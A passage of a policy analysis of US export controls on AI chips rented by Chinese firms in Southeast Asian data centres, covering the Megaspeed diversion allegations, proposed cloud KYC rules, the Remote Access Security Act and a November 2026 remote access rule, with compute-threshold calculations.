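All of these estimates treat rented and smuggled chips as separate categories. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That figure excludes chips that Chinese customers use in foreign data centres. But the same operator could both rent out chips and divert them, and US investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing both.

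Megaspeed's founders registered the company in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). According to other accounts, Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, set it up in 2023 as an AI cloud company. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

The suspicion of diversion rests largely on a gap between the number of GPUs Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Bloomberg published these figures in December 2025, and Epoch AI quotes them.

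The missing 50,000 chips would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s, because most seem to have been Blackwells. This is well over a third of the total diversion in Epoch AI's list of public allegations. But chips missing from the inspected sites could be in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, rather than in China. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted no chips.

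Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

The US government's account is hard to reconcile with those statements. The Commerce and Justice Departments said on 16 November 2026 that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export-control violations. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. After the on-site check that month, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).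 A criminal investigation would be a strange next step if the inspection had settled the matter. However, the reports from November mention no US charges against the company.

The case became a major scandal when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang. Megaspeed said the same day that it was examining its own chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Some US authorities suspect that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese espionage, which Beijing denies and Reuters has not been able to verify. Whether she passed on information is a separate question from where the chips went.

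More direct evidence of Blackwell chips in China followed on 28 November. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says two Chinese firms had installed them in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. This makes the suspicion more serious, because the United States does not allow Blackwell sales to Chinese customers. The founder's link to the building does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed, though serial numbers or shipping records could.

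Alibaba's use of Megaspeed needed no US licence before November 2026 if the chips Alibaba rented stayed in Malaysia, even if Megaspeed was diverting other chips at the same time. But if Megaspeed moved chips to Shanghai without a licence, calling the arrangement a cloud service would not make it lawful.

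## What controls on chip sales miss when computing power is rented

BIS decides whether to license a single transaction before the supplier ships any chips. A cloud operator may then rent those chips for years to customers who were not named in the application.

Take an invented example: a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor that bought 2,000 H100s in mid-2024. In reality it would not have needed a licence. But suppose that BIS had required one and approved the sale because the operator planned to serve Malaysian businesses. The licence would still have missed five things:

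- who uses the chips later;
- how much computing power one customer has in total, from all its suppliers;
- what customers use the chips for;
- changes of customer after delivery;
- rentals in which the customer receives no controlled item.

US officials and lawmakers tried a different measure for each of these, but none stopped an ordinary commercial rental in Johor before November 2026.

### Who uses the chips later

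Suppose a Singapore trading company with a parent in Shenzhen rents 40 servers from the Johor operator, and the parent uses them to train a model. The paperwork for the original chip sale cannot show this, and the operator may not know if it never asks who owns its customers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, which Justia (2024) reproduces, under which US providers of cloud infrastructure (IaaS) would have had to verify the identity of foreign persons who opened or kept accounts with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the duty would extend to the providers' foreign resellers, and compared it to the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that other industries already make.

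*First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes two other parts of the proposal. Providers would have had to report to Commerce when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also have blocked or set conditions on a customer's use of a cloud service if it believed the customer might use the service for such activity.

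Commerce based all of this on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and two executive orders, rather than on export-control law. IEEPA lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The identity checks came from President Trump's January 2021 order, and the reports on AI training came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. The cyber emergency behind the 2021 order continues, according to a presidential notice on govinfo, so the identity checks still have a legal basis.

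Commerce had not finalised the proposal by March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal since.

Even if the rule had been made final, it would have missed the Johor operator, unless the operator was reselling an American provider's service. Most of the named Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia involve Asian operators with their own chips, so Commerce would have learned little about them. It would have learned much more about data centres inside the United States. Identifying a customer also does not by itself restrict service, so a provider could have confirmed that a customer belonged to ByteDance and kept serving it unless Commerce stepped in.

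The Cloud Security Act, a more recent bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, is less demanding. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that chose not to find out who its customers were would have no suspected misuse to report.

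### One customer's total

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 400 H100s from the Johor operator and another 400 from each of five competitors. Each operator sees a medium-sized customer. On the assumptions used earlier for the ByteDance cluster, 400 H100s would take about a year to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run. All 2,400 would supply enough chip-hours for it in about two months.

Tan warns that foreign customers can hide how much computing power they use by spreading the training of advanced models over several data centres. Six unconnected sites are a poor substitute for one cluster in a single large training run. But a developer could run experiments at four of the sites and answer users' requests from the other two, and no operator or chip supplier would see how much it used in total.

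The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to control the quantity of chips exported. BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 closest US partners could keep buying with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, were in a middle tier, where the rule limited the total computing power that suppliers could ship.

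There were two main ways around the middle tier's country caps:

- **Small orders:** A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up its country's cap. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China could not use this exception.
- **Approved operators:** BIS could approve a cloud company in advance, in exchange for security and reporting commitments. A company with the broadest approval could build in many countries without applying each time, but could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

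The Johor operator's 2,000 H100s total 31.7 million TPP, so buying them all in one year would have required a licence and used about 4% of Malaysia's cap of 790 million. If it had bought 1,000 in each of two years, it could have used the small-order exception for all of them.

A country cap limits how much computing power all customers together can rent there, which would have made very large Chinese clusters in Malaysia difficult to build. But it does not limit any one customer's share, so the Johor operator could have received its chips under the cap and rented all of them to the same Chinese developer. Tan describes the rule as taking only "limited steps" towards restricting cloud access. That seems right, although the rule's separate control on model weights would have covered some of the models customers trained.

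Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official called discussions of the draft preliminary. The replacement did not come until November 2026, with the remote access rule.

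### What customers use the chips for

The same server can train a model to count cars for a retailer or missile launchers for an intelligence agency. Suppose a Beijing company rents 100 servers in Johor for image recognition. The operator can see how heavily the chips are used, but it cannot see what is in the images unless it inspects the customer's data, and the supplier who sold the chips knows even less.

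BIS addressed this in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day it gave up on the Diffusion Rule. It explained how its existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence applied to chips used for training AI models. A licence could be necessary in three situations, if the person involved knew that the model was for one of those purposes:

1. A supplier sells chips to a foreign cloud operator, knowing that the operator will use them to train the model for a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
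2. An operator that already has the chips starts using them for such training, which BIS said could be an in-country transfer.
3. A US person provides support or services for the training.

The statement explicitly mentioned cloud operators. In its second situation, BIS said that a new use of the servers could be a transfer even though they stayed in place and the operator kept them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 advisory opinion, unless one reads that opinion as covering only the customer's side of the deal. BIS later relied on a similar idea in the remote access rule.

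In companion guidance for exporters, BIS listed warning signs, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

None of this created a new licence requirement. The guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training, and it depended on knowledge that operators usually lack. If the Beijing company told the Johor operator that it was counting cars, and nothing suggested otherwise, the operator had no reason to apply for a licence. An operator who ignored a warning sign faced more legal risk, because BIS could treat ignoring it as knowledge.

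BIS could have gone further by requiring operators to ask customers about their work, but customers can lie, and a general-purpose language model has no single use for them to declare. In November 2026, BIS based its new control mainly on how much computing power a Chinese-headquartered customer receives, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems.

### Changes of customer after delivery

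Suppose the supplier's licence application named a Malaysian bank and two universities as the Johor operator's customers. Eighteen months later the bank leaves, and a Chinese developer takes over its half of the data hall. Nobody lied to BIS, because the application was accurate when the supplier filed it.

BIS can address this by attaching conditions to a licence. A condition might require the operator to get approval before taking on a Chinese-headquartered customer, and breaking it would violate the EAR. Tan writes that BIS had the authority to restrict foreign data centres' cloud services in this way but had not historically used it.

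The January 2026 rule on exports to China of H200-class chips is the clearest example of BIS using conditions for remote access. Besides the list of remote users and the customer checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions on what happens to the results. If the company that receives the chips rents them out, the exporter must verify that neither it nor its rental customers will:

- give remote access to the chips to military or military-intelligence users, or to parties on the Entity List;
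- give those parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips;
- transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user whom the application did not disclose, or without authorisation from BIS.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Taken literally, the condition on weights could prevent a developer who rents these chips from doing so. It is unclear whether BIS intended that.

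The list of remote users can go out of date, because it covers "intended" users at the time of the application and the rule does not require exporters to update it when an operator signs a new customer. BIS could add that duty to an individual licence. The rule also caps the total computing power exported to China and Macau in any chip model at half of what the supplier has shipped to US customers in that model, but it does not cap any one remote user's share.

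All these conditions applied only to chips below the rule's performance limits that were exported from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Shipments to China from a third country, even of the same chips, did not qualify for case-by-case review and still faced a presumption of denial. The conditions did not apply to our Malaysian-owned operator, whose supplier needed no licence.

The result was odd. In early 2026, a Chinese company that wanted H200s had these options:

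| What the company wanted | Treatment by BIS |
|---|---|
| Buy them from the United States for its own data centre in China | Case-by-case review, if the supplier met the conditions |
| Rent them in China from an operator that imported them under the new policy | Allowed if the company was not a barred user; the supplier had to disclose it if the operator already planned to serve it |
| Buy them for its own data centre in Johor | Presumption of denial |
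| Rent them from a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor | No licence |

BIS asked more questions about remote users in Shanghai than about the same users when they used a data centre in Johor, where they could also rent more powerful chips.

The conditions may have been hard to enforce even in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy of selling H200s there creates enforcement problems, and calls remote cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import chips. BIS would have to rely on Chinese data-centre operators to report honestly on their own customers. Tan describes Beijing's response to the H200 offer as lukewarm, which limited the conditions' practical effect.

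### Rentals in which the customer receives no controlled item

So far, the questions about the Johor operator's customers have been ones BIS could at least ask when someone sells a chip. But BIS had long treated ordinary rentals as services outside the EAR, so no licence requirement applied to the rental itself.

The Remote Access Security Act would change that by making remote access something BIS can regulate directly, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The version in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, defines remote access by five elements:

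1. A foreign person gets access to an item that is subject to US jurisdiction under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute.
2. The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The access happens on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis".
5. The Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

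Renting H100s in Johor to a customer in Shanghai would meet the first three conditions, because the H100 is subject to US jurisdiction wherever it is and the customer connects to it from another country. The fourth would usually be met when the operator has a signed contract with the customer, and the fifth is up to the Secretary.

Under the third element, the Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives in 2025 would have been using the chips remotely if they worked from a hotel, but perhaps not if they worked inside the data centre.

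#### The powers it would give BIS

The Act would let BIS issue regulations requiring licences for remote access, but would not itself ban any rental. Both the customer who gets unauthorised access and the company that provides it could face penalties. The bill leaves the standard of intent for criminal cases unchanged, so negligence alone would not make a provider criminally liable.

Commerce would also have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their possible effect on the US economy, but it would not need the committees' approval.

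Latham & Watkins links the bill's progress in the House to the newer controls on advanced chips, which drew attention to the apparent gap in BIS's powers over cloud computing.

#### The House and Senate versions

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version in December 2025. The table compares it with the House text, using McCormick's press release, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

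| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Persons connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the 2018 statute | Items on BIS's list of controlled products |
| Which services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure, meaning IaaS |
| Examples of dangerous uses | None | Surveillance that undermines human rights, training AI models for certain dangerous purposes, and offensive cyber operations |

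The differences between the House and Senate definitions of remote access are easy to miss. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner described remote access as covering people from four countries. That matches the Senate's definition but not the text the House was about to pass.

IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow. A developer that rents bare servers is using IaaS, but it could train the same model using platform as a service (PaaS), where the provider also manages the operating system and much of the training software. If the law covered only IaaS, the Johor operator might avoid it by adding a layer of software and selling access to the same chips as PaaS. IAPS recommends including PaaS, at least for services that let customers develop, train, fine-tune or run AI models.

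IAPS also points out that the House version appears to cover finished software that customers use online, which could let BIS control access to American hosted models as well as rented chips. That wording would close the platform gap, but it could also give BIS power over a vast range of ordinary online services. The IAPS recommendation suits the problem of rented chips better.

#### Its votes and present status

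An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the current version 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August, according to another tracker, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it as of early December 2026.

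Supporters have also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-2026, Mike Lawler, the House sponsor, proposed adding its full text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though it is unclear what happened to the amendment. A July news report on Senator Jim Banks' website, *Tech* (2026), named three chip bills that were likely to go into the Senate's defence bill, but Lawler's was not one of them.

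### Data centres inside the United States

The Act's biggest legal change concerns data centres in the United States. If the Johor operator opened a second site in Virginia and filled it with H100s, BIS would have no licence to attach conditions to, because a sale within the United States is not an export. Even the strictest rules on chip shipments to Malaysia would not affect this site.

The House definition applies when a foreign person uses a chip over a network from another location, even if the chip is in the United States, so BIS could require a licence for the Virginia rental too. The Senate version also depends on the user and the service, whether or not the chip was previously exported.

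Tan argues that Congress should deal with American and foreign data centres together, because restricting only foreign ones would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. The Johor operator could help its customers move there in an afternoon if it had spare capacity in Virginia.

The House version might still leave a gap, because the 2018 statute generally treats a company organised under US law as American and the bill does not add a headquarters test. If a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary rents the Virginia chips and its staff in California use them, there may be no foreign person's access to regulate. Access by engineers in Shanghai through the subsidiary's account could be regulated, but the provider would have to distinguish them from the California staff, perhaps by their internet addresses, which, as Tan notes, a virtual private network can disguise.

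The Act would also strengthen BIS's legal authority abroad. Chips that reached Johor years ago without a licence have no conditions attached. To regulate their later use under existing law, BIS has to argue that a change of customer or use is an in-country transfer. It would not need that argument under the Act, which would give it power over remote access itself.

### Missing authority and unused authority

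Regulators could restrict a rental by requiring a licence for the access itself or by limiting the supply of chips to operators who would rent them to Chinese companies. McCormick's view that BIS lacks authority over remote access is about the first method, so it conflicts less than it seems to with Tan's view that BIS had authority abroad and did not use it.

The table applies this distinction to the Johor operator before November 2026.

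| What the sale licence missed | What the US government could have done | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the chips later | Require a licence for Malaysia and make customer checks a condition | Choice |
| One customer's total | Make operators report large customers, and add up the reports | Choice, and limited staff |
| What the chips were used for | Enforce the existing controls on weapons and military intelligence | Lack of knowledge about customers' work |
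| Changes of customer after delivery | Make approval of new customers a licence condition | Choice for new chips; disputed authority for chips already delivered without a licence |
| Rentals with no controlled item | Restrict the supply of chips to the operator | Choice abroad; missing authority over the rental itself |

To control rentals in Malaysia, BIS would have had to require a licence for chip sales there and then use that licence to restrict rentals. It introduced the licence requirement in the Diffusion Rule but never enforced it. In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo complained that giving up the rule had left "no clear or consistent safeguards" against remote access. He blamed the Trump administration, but Tan notes that under Biden, BIS had also declined to set specific licensing requirements for remote use. Tan suggests that officials probably did not yet see remote access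 as an imminent threat.

New legal powers would not fix BIS's shortage of staff. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS was already struggling to enforce its controls on hardware. Customers change more often than servers, so the Johor operator's customers would need more frequent checks.

Inside the United States, the government has limited authority over rentals. BIS could not use export law to require a license for an ordinary rental of computing power in Virginia. The president's emergency powers were a possible alternative, since Commerce had proposed in 2024 to use them to identify American cloud companies' foreign customers and, in some cases, block them. But that proposal addressed malicious cyber activity, and using the same emergency to stop a Chinese company from training an ordinary commercial model would be a considerable stretch.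 A new emergency declaration might provide a better legal basis, but the Act would give BIS a clearer and more durable one.

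## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

In November 2026 BIS began to use its existing authority over the supply of chips to restrict remote access. The remote access rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre with large Chinese customers, or to turn over chips already in a data centre to such customers. Renting out computing power does not in itself require a licence under the rule. Because the rule relies on existing authority over chips, BIS could act before Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the rule applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip.

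BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

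In its press release, BIS credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed the work. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This could matter when exporters ask BIS to interpret wording that its staff did not draft.

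The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout, following a recent executive order. The new term refers to the same chips as before, not to a future kind of system.

### The licence for data centres with large Chinese customers

The main control is a new section of the EAR, section 744.24. Someone who exports, reexports or transfers an item needs a licence under it if all of these conditions hold:

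1. The item is an advanced chip, a computer that contains one, or related software or technology.
2. The person knows that the item is going to a data centre that will provide direct or indirect access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
3. The data centre will provide this computing power to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
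4. The computing power is not for a commercial recommender system.

#### Covered items

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips that BIS lists under 3A090 and the computers it lists under 4A090. It applies to the weaker class of data-centre chips as well as the H100 and its successors, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. It also applies to servers that BIS classifies as encryption products because of their security features, if they contain advanced chips.

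#### Knowledge

Whether a supplier breaks the rule depends on what it knows about later events at the time of the transaction. If a supplier ships servers to Johor in January and the operator signs a large Chinese customer in June, the supplier has not broken the rule unless the June contract was already highly probable in January.

BIS expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". If a small operator ordered 25 times as much hardware as it had ever owned, as Aolani did for ByteDance, and named no customer, a supplier that asked no questions would struggle to argue later that it had no knowledge.

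The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for items destined for data centres that will provide the computing power, regardless of which chips in them the Chinese customer uses. If ByteDance rents 800 H100s in a Johor data centre, a supplier seems to need a licence to deliver one more server there, even if a Kuala Lumpur hospital will be that server's only user. This gives operators a strong reason to put Chinese customers in separate buildings.

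#### Direct or indirect access, "to or for" a company

The word "indirect" covers access through resellers. If a Johor operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore cloud company, which rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the developer has indirect access. The word "for" probably also covers a contractor that trains a model on the developer's behalf and delivers the finished weights, even though the developer never logs in. It is less clear whether either word covers a customer who only sends requests to a hosted model.

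BIS does not seem to require the user to be in another country. The rule's summary refers to data centres that "remotely supply" computing power, but BIS's fuller description of section 744.24 covers access in general. Under that description, the four engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 could not avoid the rule by working inside the data centre, though they could perhaps avoid the Remote Access Security Act that way.

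#### The threshold and linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore supplies about 12.7 million TPP if the sites are linked. If they are not, each site is counted separately at about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

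Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves customers headquartered in China.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system picks the videos, products or advertisements that each user sees. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems.

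The same chips can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. Cloud providers generally say they do not look. It is also unclear whether exempt computing power counts towards the threshold. If ByteDance rented 1,000 H100s in Johor and used half of them for TikTok's recommendations, the whole cluster would be above the threshold, at 15.8 million TPP, but the non-exempt half would be well below it.

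#### Case-by-case review

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but its January 2026 policy kept the presumption of denial for chip sales to Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China (Federal Register, 2026). A supplier therefore has a better chance of approval if it provides 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator for rental to Alibaba than if it sells them to Alibaba's own data centre in Malaysia.

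Treating rented chips differently from owned ones makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a rental customer, and BIS can require it to do so as a licence condition, whereas a customer that owns the chips keeps them. The distinction makes less sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, since they can do almost the same thing with rented chips as with chips they own.

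### The licence for shipments to five countries

BIS also requires a licence to ship any advanced chip to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer one within any of those countries. The requirement applies to any quantity and regardless of the customer's nationality, so even a single H100 server for a Malaysian university needs a licence.

BIS justifies the requirement by saying that these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. That concern is about smuggling rather than renting, but the requirement affects rentals too. BIS can now ask who a Malaysian-owned operator's customers will be and make its approval depend on the answer, even when the planned Chinese use is below 12 million TPP.

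The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also restored its older licence requirements for three groups of countries of concern. A shipment to a Japanese-owned operator in Japan does not need a licence on the basis of its destination, but it can still need one under section 744.24. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period, which runs to 19 December 2026.

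#### The exemption for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This exemption requires regular reporting, which Stan says is monthly. Stan says the exempt companies file the reports, but Morrison Foerster more precisely assigns the duty to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, which may not be the American company receiving the chips. If Microsoft ordered servers from Dell for a data centre in Johor, Dell would probably have to report the shipment.

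Read literally, the word "or" would extend the exemption to a subsidiary with its head office in Texas even if its parent is a Singapore cloud company. The subsidiary could then equip a data centre in Singapore with chips that its parent could not import without a licence. BIS may not accept this reading, particularly if the Texas office had little to do with the business.

#### Chip designers in the five countries

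The list of countries also affects chip designers. Under an existing rule, chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list, or the manufacturer can overcome the presumption another way. BIS has now removed some of those alternatives, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

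Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Johor might have tried to have its own chips made in Taiwan through a design firm in Singapore. That would now be harder, though a Chinese-owned design firm that wanted the finished chips for itself already faced the headquarters test.

### American-owned clouds in Singapore and Malaysia

An American-owned cloud in Singapore still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, because the exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security says section 744.24 covers data centres "wherever located" and gives American owners no exemption from it. Morrison Foerster also mentions the exemption only for the five-country requirement.

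The two requirements work together like this:

| Data centre | Chips for local customers only | Chips for a site that supplies more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor | Licence needed because of the destination | Licence needed under both requirements |
| American-owned, in Singapore or Johor | No licence, but the shipper must report | Licence needed under section 744.24 |
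| Japanese-owned, in Osaka | No licence | Licence needed under section 744.24 |
| In Virginia, whoever owns it | No licence | No licence |

The shared ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, which ChinaTalk includes in its estimates, would therefore need a licence if it is above the threshold and ByteDance uses it for more than recommendations. Oracle can bring new servers into Malaysia for its other customers without a licence, but it needs one to put them in a data centre that serves ByteDance on that scale.

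### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and the threshold is *more than* 12,000,000, so the smallest number of H100s that exceeds it is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, rounded up to 758

Nvidia sells the B200 in a version for eight-chip servers and a slightly faster one for racks of 72. Without sparsity, they reach about 2,250 and 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving them TPPs of 36,000 and 40,000.

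| Chip | TPP | Fewest chips that exceed the threshold | Fewest complete systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200, server version | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| B200, rack version | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |

Exactly 300 of the rack-version chips come to 12,000,000, which is within the limit. In practice an operator would stop at four full racks, which hold 288 chips. TechRepublic's figures for the ByteDance project imply a price of about $69,000 per chip, including the rest of the system. At that price, a cluster of 301 chips, just over the limit, costs about $21 million, which is a substantial purchase for a start-up but a small one for a cloud company.

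#### The time needed for a large training run

The AI Diffusion Rule treated 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over a full training run as the threshold for the most advanced models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at roughly 10²⁵, a tenth of that. The largest models of late 2026 have probably used more than 10²⁶.

Because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, a cluster's peak speed is its aggregate TPP divided by the bit length. The type of chip makes no difference. The time for a training run in seconds is therefore

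time = operations × bits ÷ (aggregate TPP × 10¹² × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run actually achieves. Chips lose much of their peak while they wait for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. With 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster at the threshold has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second (758 H100s at 989.5 trillion each), and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

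10²⁶ × 16 ÷ (12,000,000 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

This is about 3,860 days, or ten and a half years. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve it to a little over five years, on the optimistic assumption that utilisation stayed the same. At 30% utilisation, the 16-bit run would take 14 years.

So a customer just below the threshold cannot train a frontier model on that cluster in a useful time. Finishing in 90 days would take about 43 times as much computing power, or some 32,500 H100s with 16-bit arithmetic. The customer could train a GPT-4-scale model (10²⁵ operations) in about a year, or repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run (2.788 million chip-hours) in about five months if the chips ran without interruption.

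The last column applies the same formula to the reported rentals. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation for all of them, which favours the larger clusters.

| Customer and place | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 90,000 | 119 | 33 |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 49 | 78 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 7.6 | 509 |
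| Company that sent four engineers, Malaysia | 2,400 | 3.2 | 1,219 |

All four are above the threshold, including two that were too small for a frontier training run. BIS could have set the limit dozens of times higher and still prevented such runs, but it says it is also concerned with *running* advanced models, and a few hundred B200s can run a large model for many users. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to assemble a large total from many small rentals.

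### Three operators in Johor

How the rule affects an operator depends on when and how much it supplies. The three operators below are hypothetical. All are Malaysian-owned, and none of their Chinese customers' work qualifies for the recommender exemption.

#### An operator below the threshold

The first company owns 2,000 H100s and rents 400 of them, or 6.3 million TPP, to a developer in Beijing. It can continue without a licence under section 744.24. If it wants to buy more chips from anywhere, its supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and BIS can ask about the Beijing developer when it reviews the application.

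If the developer asks for another 400 H100s, its total would rise to 12.7 million TPP. The operator would then need a licence before agreeing, even though all 800 chips have been in its data hall for years. Without a licence, it could still offer 357 more, which would bring the developer to 757 chips and 11.98 million TPP. Operators will probably make many such offers, and a sudden increase in contracts for 757 H100s would be a fairly obvious sign that they are doing so.

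#### An operator already above the threshold

Suppose a data centre was already renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company when BIS published the rule on 19 November. To continue, it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because the operator must obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it. BIS's general regulations allow up to 90 days for deciding an application or referring it to the president, and that period can be paused while BIS waits for information. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore still be waiting at the deadline. BIS could extend the deadline or announce that it will not act against operators with pending applications, but an operator would be unwise to count on that.

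The operator could also cut the customer back to 757 chips, which should put the customer below the threshold. But if the customer has a five-year contract for 5,000 chips, the operator may have to rely on a clause that excuses it when the law changes.

#### An operator whose customer changes after delivery

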